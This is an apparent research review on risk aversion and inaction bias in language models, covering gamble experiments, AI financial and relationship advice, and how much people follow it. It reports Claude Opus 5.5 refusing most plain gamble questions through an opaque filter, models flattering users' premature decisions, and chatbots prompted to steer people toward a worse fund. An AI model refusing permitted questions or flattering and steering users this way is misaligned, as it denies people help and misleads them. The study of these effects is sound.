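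Newer models more often ignore the scenario. Among the answers that followed the expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose in all seven model families, with the largest increase from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6. A model's explanation may not reveal what drove its choice, but the choices also fit this pattern. The scenario measurably shifted GPT-4o's certainty equivalent in ten of the conditions tested and GPT-5.6's in only one.

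This may not be an improvement. Only the numbers matter in an abstract gamble over tokens, but someone who says they would lose their house if the bet failed has given a good reason to turn down a favourable bet.

The trend toward risk neutrality isn't universal. In gambles with no story, Llama 4 was more cautious than Llama 3.3, and GLM-5.2 more cautious than GLM-4.6.

### Larger stakes

In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues used dollars and raised the gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million. The gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, so the largest version paid $5 million or $15 million. The question included the expected value, so no model had to calculate it.

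GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the expected value for certainty. Over the same range, that share rose from about 5% to about 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout.

At 24%, Sonnet 5 is indifferent between the largest gamble and a sure $7.6 million. A person with no other money who valued every doubling of their wealth equally would accept about $8.7 million instead of the gamble. Sonnet 5 is quite cautious by that standard, while Gemini and Opus 5 are close to it at about $8.5 million.

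It is sensible for most people to grow more careful as the stakes rise. A household with some savings can treat a $10 bet as trivial, but $5 million and $15 million would each change its members' lives, and the first $5 million would make the most difference. The same caution would cost a large fund a lot of money if it makes many such bets. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a fund manager who tried a model on small sums would misjudge how it handled large ones.

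### Choosing for a person

An adviser chooses on someone else's behalf, so Mikaelson and colleagues also asked models to play the 20-token gamble for themselves, for a person and for another AI. In the last two cases, the model had to estimate what the person or AI would prefer. The table gives the certainty equivalents, where about 9.5 to 10 is risk-neutral.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
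|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

When choosing for a person, three models were clearly cautious, and one of them, Kimi K3, gave up more than a fifth of the expected value. Gemini was slightly cautious. Llama 4 Maverick also became more cautious, but only moved from mildly risk-seeking to roughly risk-neutral.

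These lower figures may reflect the models' estimates of human preferences rather than the models' own preferences. People tend to be risk-averse, so a model that assumes this could serve them better than GPT-5.6, which made the same choices for everyone. Mikaelson and colleagues had no people play the gamble, so we can't tell from their data whether 7.76 is a fair estimate of what people want or an exaggeration.

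Models were usually more cautious when the tokens had a real-world meaning. When each token was worth $10 to the person, Gemini's certainty equivalent fell by another 0.67 tokens. Seven of the nine models were more cautious when the tokens were worth money to a person than when the model itself received worthless tokens, with differences of 0.27 to 1.42 tokens. GPT-5.6 still showed no change.

### Realistic scenarios

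The same researchers wrote 13 scenarios with more detail. Six were about human affairs such as medicine, farming and public transport, and seven were about an AI's own resources or standing. Most models were close to risk-neutral in most of the scenarios. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only in the one about a teachers' pension fund.

In that scenario, one fund returns 5.5% a year for a decade. The other has an even chance of returning either 12% or 2% a year for the whole decade. After ten years, $100 grows to about $171 in the first fund and to either $311 or $122 in the second, an average of $216. An investor who chooses the first fund gives up about a fifth of the expected final sum to avoid the risk of ending up with $122.

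In its sample answer, Claude Opus 5 calculated the expected return but still chose the safe fund. The reason it gave was that a pension fund has fixed obligations, so a shortfall would hurt teachers more than a surplus would help them. This argument is reasonable, and the answer shows that a model can pass up the higher expected value without misjudging the odds.

Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 scenarios. Its largest shifts came in scenarios about an AI's autonomy, influence, energy and computing power, and "risk aversion" may be the wrong name for some of them. In one version of the autonomy scenario, the AI could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14 and explained that it did not value independence for its own sake. A model that places no value on extra autonomy gives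 up nothing by declining the gamble, whatever its risk preferences. GPT-5.6 and Gemini treated autonomy as something to maximise and took a similar gamble.

### Refusals by Claude Opus 5.5

Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions. In the token gamble, it always refused when playing for itself, and refused 69% of the time when playing for a person with no money at stake. In the detailed scenarios, it refused 70% of the questions about AI and 33% of those about human affairs. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none.

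Opus 5.5's refusals reveal very little about how it weighs risks, although the paper's introduction describes them as more extreme risk aversion. In the autonomy scenario, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. A model that disliked the gamble could have taken the sure option in both cases. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reasons and also blocked up to a third of the answers to some plain bets with no story.

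### Investments with a stated return

Although some recent results point toward risk neutrality, Buchanan and Foster found in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026) that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse, to degrees that varied by developer. The models chose between assets described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. For example, one asset might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% and 20%.

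A risk-neutral investor always takes the higher expected return. Buchanan and Foster estimated how much return each model would give up to reduce the variation. In a simple formula for this trade-off, an asset is worth its expected return minus *r* times the square of its standard deviation. The first asset is worth 0.05 − 0.01*r* and the second 0.12 − 0.04*r*, so an investor prefers the first, safer asset only if *r* is greater than about 2.3.

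The question included the expected return, so bad arithmetic can't explain the caution. The models had to answer with a single token, roughly one word or letter, so they couldn't reason in writing first. This may explain part of the difference from Mikaelson and colleagues' results. The subject probably matters too, since GPT-5.6 and Gemini also became cautious about the pension fund when they could reason. Texts about investing are full of advice to balance return against risk, and a model may repeat that advice whenever a question sounds like finance.

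The estimates also depend on how the researchers present the options. Changing an asset's position in the list could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third asset that was plainly worse could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. The models' rankings of the assets were fairly stable, so these effects matter mainly in close decisions. Buchanan and Foster didn't test people, so the finding that all twelve models were risk-averse doesn't show that they were more risk-averse than a typical investor.

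### The narrow range of model attitudes

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone through hidden winds, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and dividing money among investments. Each participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. Using both measures helps distinguish a model that overestimates danger from one that reacts more cautiously to the same perceived danger. The distinction is less clear in the drone task because participants rated the danger after the flight.

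For each model and task, the researchers fitted a curve of decisions against perceived danger and used its average height to measure risk attitude. People ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) fell in a narrow band near the human average.

Five of the six models kept the same order of caution in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive model with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments.

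The models' range is narrow partly because there are only six of them. If risk attitudes follow a bell curve, six people picked at random will on average span only about half the range that 100 people do, so six models would look like a narrow group next to 100 people even if models varied just as much. The more useful finding is that the models fall near the human average, which counts against the idea that they are generally more cautious than people.

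In two of these tasks, the cautious choice also requires more action. A cautious drone pilot keeps correcting for the wind, and a cautious nurse treats an uncertain case as urgent, so an adviser with a strong omission bias might look reckless in both.

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, found that Llama-3.3-70B was more cautious than people in a foraging game. Players choose one of nine locations. Each step forward raises both the reward and the risk of a predator attack, and players have to learn that risk from experience. In the second half of the solo rounds, 100 copies of the model chose an average location of 4.26, compared with 4.94 for 764 people. The copies also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.70 compared with 1.36.

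The difference in averages is half a human standard deviation, so the model was well within the normal range. Despite its caution, the model earned slightly more per round than people did (11.62 compared with 11.40), and predators caught it less often (in 24% of rounds compared with 33%). Both the model and people could have earned more by going further forward. When the researchers told the model to act as someone who seeks risk, it chose an average location of 7.18 and earned 14.68.

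The narrow spread is not very surprising, because every copy of the model had the same training and instructions, whereas the 764 people had different histories. With the risk-averse description, the average location fell to 3.11, so a short text about the player's attitude can move this model across a wider range than most people cover.

### Are models still more risk-averse than people?

Only experiments that give models and people the same task can answer this directly. Four of them report a direction.

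| Experiment | Task | More cautious than people | Near the human average | Less cautious than people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Bomb risk game | GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B | | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Li and colleagues | Betting on coloured boxes | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Sun and colleagues | Drone, triage, investment | | Six models from 2025 | |
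| Okada and colleagues | Foraging | Llama-3.3-70B | | |

GPT-4o was more risk-averse than people in both experiments that included it, and a few other models were in one task each, but this is not true of models in general. The models that were more risk-averse than people are all old now.

GPT-4o also shows why risk aversion needs to be measured separately from omission bias and status quo bias. It was more risk-averse than people, but it had no measurable bias toward inaction in the OMIT benchmark and preferred change to the status quo in Malberg and colleagues' management scenarios.

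No study has directly compared the leading models of late 2026 with people on the same gambles. GPT-5.6 is almost certainly less risk-averse than a typical person in the 20-token gamble, because it is risk-neutral and most people are not. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 may well be about as risk-averse as people when they choose on someone's behalf. If these models are too cautious anywhere, it is probably in decisions about large sums and investments, where even GPT-5.6 gives up some expected value. Nobody has yet measured how much people would give up in the same decisions.

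## What models advise people to do, and whether people follow it

Advice differs from a model's choice in a lottery because the people asking describe their own circumstances and can ignore the answer. Recent studies find that models recommend owning more shares than most people do, while their advice about troubled relationships tends toward staying. People often move toward the advice, but usually only part of the way.

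Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults online for *AI Financial Advice* and found that 48% had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice.

### Financial advice over a lifetime

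Each person in Choukhmane and colleagues' survey wrote a description of their finances, a question about spending and a question about investing. The researchers used these prompts to simulate 1,000 lives from the age of 22. Every simulated year has the same steps:

1. A program picks prompts by someone of similar age, income and employment, and replaces the figures with those of the simulated person.
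2. GPT-5.2 answers in 200 words or fewer.
3. A second model turns the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The program draws random changes in pay, employment and share prices, and the next year begins with whatever savings result.

People who followed the advice every year held about 65% of their savings in shares on average. The survey respondents held about 30%, and a third of them held no shares, so the advice is less cautious than people's actual behavior. It is close to what people choose when they actively manage a retirement account, so part of the gap probably comes from people who have never made a choice.

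A single round of advice would raise the respondents' average by only about 5 points. GPT-5.2 tended to recommend where to put new savings and seldom told people to move old ones. This is the closest the study comes to finding a status quo bias. If an investor wants 60% in shares and a good year raises the figure to 65%, the investor in the economists' model sells some shares, while one who follows GPT-5.2's advice stays near 65%. The recommended portfolios followed the market's drift almost one for one, compared with about 0.5 in an earlier study of real households. Giving GPT-5.2 the current portfolio did not change this. After a boom, doing nothing leaves the investor with more risk than planned, so it isn't the cautious option.

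To compare the advice with theory, Choukhmane and colleagues looked for the preferences that would lead a rational investor to behave in this way. In their model, the value of spending an amount *c* in a year is

*c*^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where a higher γ means stronger risk aversion. The best fit was γ = 5.3. Someone with that value would accept about $58,000 a year for certain instead of an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000. This may sound very cautious, but it is within the usual range for such models.

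For people aged 25 to 45, GPT-5.2 recommends fewer shares than the theory does. The theory calls for more because young people have decades of pay ahead to make up for losses. Emergency savings probably explain some of the difference. Keeping money readily available came up in 84% of the answers, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned it.

The advice on spending is more cautious than the theory. In retirement, over 98% of recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, while the theoretical investor almost never withdraws so little. After a job loss, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by about 50%, roughly in line with the lost income, even for people with enough savings to avoid the cut. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results overall.

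### The client's attitude to risk

Models also have a default attitude to investment risk, but it seems to matter little once a client states their own. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave three older models an investment firm's questionnaire 100 times each, asking them to answer as an individual investor. GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 as moderate. The study has no human or theoretical benchmark, so it can't show whether the models were too cautious. When the prompt described the investor as risk-averse, the average risk scores fell from 20–25 to about 10. When it described a risk-seeker, they rose to 34–39.

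Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, found a similar dependence in actual recommendations. They invented 1,000 clients and had four GPT models build each one a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted simpler statistical models to predict the portfolios from the clients' details. For most of the GPT models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight and income carried very little. For GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, the weight was spread more evenly. Ross and Lo argue that no good adviser would rely so heavily on one answer, but they don't say how cautious the portfolios should have been.

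Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, compared models' advice with real portfolios. They described 100 American households to seven current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and varied only the client's willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10. Real households with the same characteristics hold between 26% and 37% of their financial assets in shares across the whole scale, but the models' recommendations differed by 48 to 72 percentage points between the two ends. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash always recommended no shares for a client who answered 0.

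The advice is more cautious than real portfolios for cautious clients and bolder for risk-takers, so its average effect depends on who asks. In a Swiss and German sample that Bakshi and colleagues also used, more than half the people rated themselves between 0 and 2, which suggests that more clients may get the more cautious advice. However, real portfolios are a weak standard for judging the advice because many households rarely adjust them.

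The larger problem is that people don't answer the risk question consistently. When an American survey asked the same people twice, two years apart, 41% chose a different one of the four answers the second time. Bakshi and colleagues gave the models 800 of these households, changing only the answer to the risk question. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by at most 4.2 points.

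Statistical theory gives a rough idea of how much an adviser should react. If ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers and *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that age, wealth and other facts predict, the right weight for a new answer is

λ = (ρ − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

A one-level change in the answer should therefore move the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude by only a third of a level. By this standard, the models reacted 2.4 to 3.3 times as strongly as they should have. The calculation treats every change of answer as noise, but some people had surely changed their minds, since the two interviews came before and after the 2008 financial crisis. Even with a higher reliability of 0.68, the models reacted 1.4 to 1.8 times as strongly as they should have.

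When the models were told that clients' answers about risk are unreliable, they recommended an average of 22% in shares, instead of 4%, to clients who had refused to take any risk. This corrects the advice for clients who ticked the wrong box, but it overrides the wishes of those who meant their answer. Asking the client worked better. In a scripted test where the client's answer was mistakenly one level off, one follow-up question cut the resulting change in advice from 33.5 points to 1.9.

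### Relationships, jobs and health

Researchers have studied personal advice less precisely, because nobody can calculate the right answer to "Should I leave him?" In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) gave four inexpensive models 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum and compared their answers with the highest-voted comments. The comparison used a leave ratio, based on phrases about leaving and staying, which is higher when advice leans toward leaving.

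| Posts | Reddit comments | DeepSeek v3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-4.1-nano | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| At least 70% of comments favoured leaving | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The second row is mostly posts about controlling partners, infidelity and threats to safety. In one, a woman's partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships. The top commenter wrote, "This is textbook abuse. Leave." A model suggested talking openly with him about how his behaviour made her feel.

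These figures do not show that models favour staying more than people in general do, because votes on the forum reward blunt verdicts, and van Nuenen considers its advice more extreme than what friends or family would give. The models' response to harm is more informative. On the 891 posts where all four models classified the problem as harmful, their average leave ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.64 on Reddit. On posts where none of them did, the models' average was 0.28. Harm changed their advice, but less than one might expect. Part of the gap in recommendations to leave comes from the models' default style, since asking them to answer like a commenter on the forum closed 38% of it.

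Advice to stay in a situation can still include things to do. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of how models flatter their users, found that models' answers were closer than people's to suggestions of self-care, professional help, talking openly and deep breathing, all of which are actions. The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) reports that both people and chatbots giving mental health advice are far more likely to suggest doing more than to suggest cutting back. *People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems*, a post about the same research, describes eight studies of this tendency.

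Models may tend to recommend adding something to a person's life rather than ending something in it, which would explain all of this. They would then advise someone in an unhappy relationship to try couples counselling, which takes effort but leaves the relationship in place. That would be closer to status quo bias than to omission bias, because an adviser biased against action would not recommend so many tasks.

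Models can also encourage drastic change. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) reports a test of six commercial models with invented users about to make a premature decision. In one scenario, a 29-year-old office worker plans to quit and become a full-time writer, and asks "Good choice, right?" Adding emotional context made five of the six models more likely to endorse such decisions, while Claude Opus showed no significant change.

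These users had already decided and wanted approval, so the result probably reflects a tendency to agree with the user more than a preference for change. The same model could well advise an undecided employee to stay and congratulate a determined one on leaving. The wording of questions can also affect how results are read. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) includes questions such as whether to quit a job over unfair pay, where a tendency to answer "no" could be mistaken for a preference for staying.

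### How far advice moves people

In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people trolley dilemmas with advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five. People's judgments moved toward the advice, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. This was an early sign that a model's moral leanings could spread to its users. Cheung, Maier and Lieder published their results on omission bias in 2025, but Maier told Dolan they had not examined how users react to biased advice.

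The largest trial of personal advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. People reported following health advice (73.0% in one breakdown) somewhat more often than career advice (64.8%). The rate stayed above 60% even when the advice was consequential or hard to reverse.

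These figures are probably too high as a measure of influence. In a control group that had only chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so the difference is about 16 points. The trial also relied on what people said they did, and someone who already planned to see a doctor could truthfully report following advice to see one.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, observed people's decisions directly. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their own. Of the participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those (about 77% of all participants) moved toward the recommendation, typically about halfway.

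Random assignment also allows a cleaner estimate of how much people follow advice. On a scale where the conservative portfolio is 0 and the aggressive one is 1, the two groups' average final portfolios were 0.37 apart, so 37% of the difference in advice carried through to people's own pensions. If the same rate applied elsewhere, a model that recommended holding 10 percentage points less in shares would lower its users' shareholdings by about 4 points.

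A short explanation of the recommended portfolio made no detectable difference. Giving a bad reason may have more effect than giving none, at least on moral questions. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a poor justification.

The effect can be larger when a model is trying to persuade. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index fund providers, one of which was certain to leave them with more money, although the fees made this hard to see. Compared with no advice, a chatbot told to promote the better provider raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points, and one told to promote the worse provider lowered it by 29.3 points. Human amateurs paid a commission for the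 same task had less influence. These numbers are probably an upper limit for ordinary advice, because an assistant with an unintended lean toward inaction isn't trying to persuade anyone.

### Advice for and against the current choice

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the British government, tested AI advice on decisions in which people tend to reason badly. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes its trial with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group answered questions without AI. Another had to send at least one message to Gemini 2.5 Flash before answering each question.

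In one question, the participant has booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and a library then offers a better room for free. Half the participants read that they had paid a non-refundable $300, and the other half read that they had paid $30 and still owed $270. The larger payment raised the share who stayed with the hotel by 29 percentage points without AI and by 16 points with it.

In another question, a taxi driver has taken a route on which 11% of drivers arrive late, and could switch next time to one on which 15% do. Reading that the first trip had gone badly raised the share of people who chose to switch by 32 percentage points without AI and by 10 with it.

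In both cases the AI made people more likely to choose the better option, which meant giving up an existing choice in the first and keeping one in the second. This fits the pattern in the moral dilemmas, where models seem to choose the option with the better outcome when one is plainly better. We can infer little from this about close decisions. BIT also found that the AI strengthened one bias, the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes another look more attractive. It found too that people who had used the AI did no better on similar questions afterwards without it.

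Dropout weakens these comparisons. Only 70% of the people who had to consult the AI finished, compared with 94% of those without it, and those who stayed may have been more patient. BIT does not report how many people changed their decision, because participants answered each question only once.

Access to advice can also make people more willing to commit to an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI suspended judgment at a rate of 0.36, but the rate fell close to zero when they had the option of asking an AI. Declining to answer is a form of inaction, so even a cautious adviser might make its users less hesitant than they would be alone.

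### A long conversation with no effect

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

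The average donation was £25.80 after talking to GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. A calculation from the reported figures suggests that, compared with no advice, talking to GPT-5.5 could have lowered the average donation by up to about £10 or raised it by up to about £1.

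People ignored GPT-5.5 even though they rated it as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The content of its advice may explain why. When the researchers put the donation question to GPT-5.5 directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It endorsed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged them.

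GPT-5.5 suggested giving less than half as much once it was talking to people, who on average kept most of the money. This is a serious problem for most experiments on omission bias and the tendency to answer "no", because they ask a model isolated questions. A preference for inaction could fade in the same way when the user is eager to act. If the user already wants to wait, agreement with the user and a preference for inaction would both lead the model to advise waiting.

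## Where the tendencies come from and what reduces them

A model could learn to favour inaction from the human text in its first round of training, or from the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant. The most direct evidence points to fine-tuning, but it comes from a single family of models, and several newer assistants have become less cautious about risk. Prompting a model to think before it answers can remove much of the bias toward inaction, but some prompts that sound just as sensible make it much worse.

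### One model before and after fine-tuning

Cheung, Maier and Lieder's fourth experiment compared the base model of Meta's Llama 3.1 with the chat version and with Centaur, a Llama 3.1 base model that researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chat version had a strong omission bias and a strong tendency to answer "no", while the base model and Centaur had neither.

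The base model's result is weak evidence on its own. Base models don't reliably answer questions, and one that answered roughly at random would have a net inaction tilt of zero. Centaur is a better comparison because it can answer such questions and, like the chatbots, has been fine-tuned. Its result suggests that something specific to chatbot training produces these biases, rather than fine-tuning in general.

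Maier attributes the problem to the use of people's ratings in training. Ratings could miss it because a rater normally compares two answers to the same question. One rater may like a careful "no" to "Do you leave the call to help your roommate?", and another may like a careful "no" to "Do you stay on the call rather than help?", without either seeing that the two answers contradict each other. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because chatbot training also includes example answers and safety rules, and any of these could be responsible.

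The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study in which training models as assistants made their choices less like people's. Centaur's choices matched people's much better, even on new tasks. These findings fit the Llama result, though a model can differ from people without favouring inaction.

Fine-tuning also doesn't explain why some chat models have the bias and others hardly do. In the OMIT benchmark, the small chat version of Llama 3.1 leaned strongly toward inaction and the large one only slightly. Pretraining may account for some of the differences. Researchers who tested for 32 cognitive biases fine-tuned models on each other's instruction data and found that the pattern of biases depended mainly on pretraining. The two findings are compatible if pretraining disposes a model toward certain biases and chatbot training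 brings them out.

### Copying what people do

The base version of Llama 3.1 was trained on a vast amount of human writing but showed no omission bias, which counts against the simplest theory, that models just absorb the bias from people. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) suspected a subtler cause, that a model copies whatever a text says people do, even when the behaviour is no evidence of which option is better. They tested this with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B in *Mimicry Without Understanding*.

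In one experiment, researchers invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that they had exactly the same value. They told some copies of each model that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and told others the reverse. Each copy then chose between a lottery and a sure amount. The lottery paid 10 units, with an equal chance of either currency, and the sure amount was 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. The models took the sure amount more often when it was in the popular currency. This preference weakened when taking the sure amount meant giving up more units, most clearly when the sure amount was only 5.

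That choice could be reasonable, since people might have some unstated reason for liking Tenits. In the second experiment, the models were instead told that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as would anyone who just wants more money. This removed that justification, but the models still favoured the currency that people had chosen.

Two further experiments dealt with loss aversion. In the first, the models read invented results about coin tosses with a $6 prize. Some copies read that most people had turned down a toss that could lose them $5, while others read that most people had accepted one that could lose them $6. In the second, the models read one of three research reviews, which estimated people's loss aversion (λ) at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The more loss aversion a review reported, the more the models showed in their own choices, even when the text called it a bias.

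In the experiment with the reviews, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that read about strong loss aversion and then turned down a fair bet may have been following instructions. All four experiments also described the human behaviour in the prompt, so they can't show that a model becomes biased by reading such papers during training. They are more relevant to an assistant that searches the web before giving advice, which might find an article about investors panicking in a falling market and treat the panic as a recommendation.

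### Fine-tuning on ethical answers

In 2024, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model with few safety restrictions, on short exchanges in which an assistant is harmless, helpful or honest. They used about 60 exchanges for each quality. In one, a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant declines. Mistral had mostly described itself as risk-neutral before the training, but after training on all three qualities, it described itself as risk-averse 98% of the time.

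Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, repeated the experiment with another version of Mistral and four other models. They call the versions without the added ethical training "base models", but these were already chat assistants, so the experiment tests the effect of ethical training beyond what chat assistants usually get.

The table shows Mistral's results. In the bet, the model could stake any part of $10, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Each dollar staked earns about 16 cents on average (0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67), so a risk-neutral player stakes the full $10. This is a better test than the bet in the 2024 version, which had an average return of zero.

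| Mistral's extra training | Called itself risk-averse (out of 100) | Stated willingness to take risks (0–10) | Average stake in the bet | Score for investing in shares (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 6.28 | $5.65 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 100 | 6.27 | $3.62 | 5.40 |
| Helpful | 100 | 7.02 | $4.71 | 6.92 |
| Honest | 100 | 6.03 | $3.77 | 6.26 |
| All three | 100 | 4.05 | $1.05 | 3.49 |

The model with all three kinds of training was more cautious on every measure, and it staked nothing when the endowment rose to $100 or $1,000. Results for the models with one kind of training are harder to interpret. The model trained only to be helpful described itself as risk-averse every time, yet it reported a greater willingness to take risks than the original and put more money into shares. These models' self-descriptions are therefore a poor guide to their choices, and the 98% from 2024 measures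 only self-description.

The extra training may also have damaged the model. Its score fell from 70% to 17% on a test of recognising sentiment and from 33% to 10% on riddles. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the change in sentiment may have made it more pessimistic. It also stopped responding to some instructions. The original Mistral staked $8.76 when told to be risk-loving and $1.78 when told to be risk-averse, but the model with all three kinds of training staked nothing in either case. Ouyang and colleagues treat this as a lasting aversion to risk, but a model that had partly lost the ability to adapt to its instructions would behave the same way.

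This is a known danger of training on a narrow set of examples. Such training can leave strong traces of its subject in a model's internal activity, even on unrelated text, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of them. Chatbot developers train on far more varied material than 178 short exchanges, so the size of the effect in Mistral is weak evidence of its size in commercial assistants.

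Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10-point rise in a model's score on ethical questions lowers its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, depending on the task. They had thousands of answers, but from only five models, and the effect of the extra training varied. It raised Mistral's ethics score considerably but lowered GPT-4o's average from about 94% to about 92%. GPT-4o's risk preferences barely moved, as their theory predicts, but because its ethics score didn't rise, this result can't show what happens when a well-trained assistant is made more ethical.

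### The drop in the investment score

Ouyang and colleagues also report that Mistral's average "investment score" fell from 0.124 to 0.001, and warn that ethically trained models could lead companies to invest far too little. The score comes from 9,348 transcripts of calls in which large American companies discussed their results with investors. The researchers cut each transcript into pieces of under 2,000 words and asked the model how the company planned to change its capital spending over the next year. They converted the answers into numbers and averaged them:

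- "increase substantially" counted as 1 and "increase" as 0.5
- "no change" counted as 0
- "decrease" counted as −0.5 and "decrease substantially" as −1
- "no information is provided" also counted as 0

The last rule matters a great deal because most of a call is about other things, such as sales or new products, so the honest answer for many pieces is that they contain no information about capital spending. A model that learned to give that answer would score close to zero without being pessimistic. The scores fit this explanation. Training for honesty alone lowered the average to 0.009, while training for harmlessness lowered it only to 0.050, although one would expect harmlessness to be more closely related to caution. At least half of the transcripts scored zero after all three kinds of training.

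A check on 500 transcripts supports the same conclusion. The scores of all five models fell to nearly zero after the full training. GPT-4o's score fell even though its ethics score had not risen, so greater ethicality can't explain the drop in that model.

The lower scores were not always worse forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues compared them with what the companies spent two quarters later. By a rough calculation from their figures, a typical difference in score between companies was associated with two to three times as large a difference in spending for the models with one kind of training as for the original Mistral. But the score after all three kinds of training had no reliable relationship with spending. An adviser who more often says "I can't tell from the text" can be more useful. The question was also about the company's plans, so it didn't measure anyone's willingness to take a risk.

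### From refusing a request to advising against action

Developers also write documents describing how they want their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These rules mainly cover the model's own conduct, such as whether to explain how to build a bomb. When a model declines a request, it does nothing and in effect says "no". A model trained on many such examples could learn more broadly that doing nothing and saying "no" are the safe choices, and then apply that lesson when a user asks whether to report a colleague.

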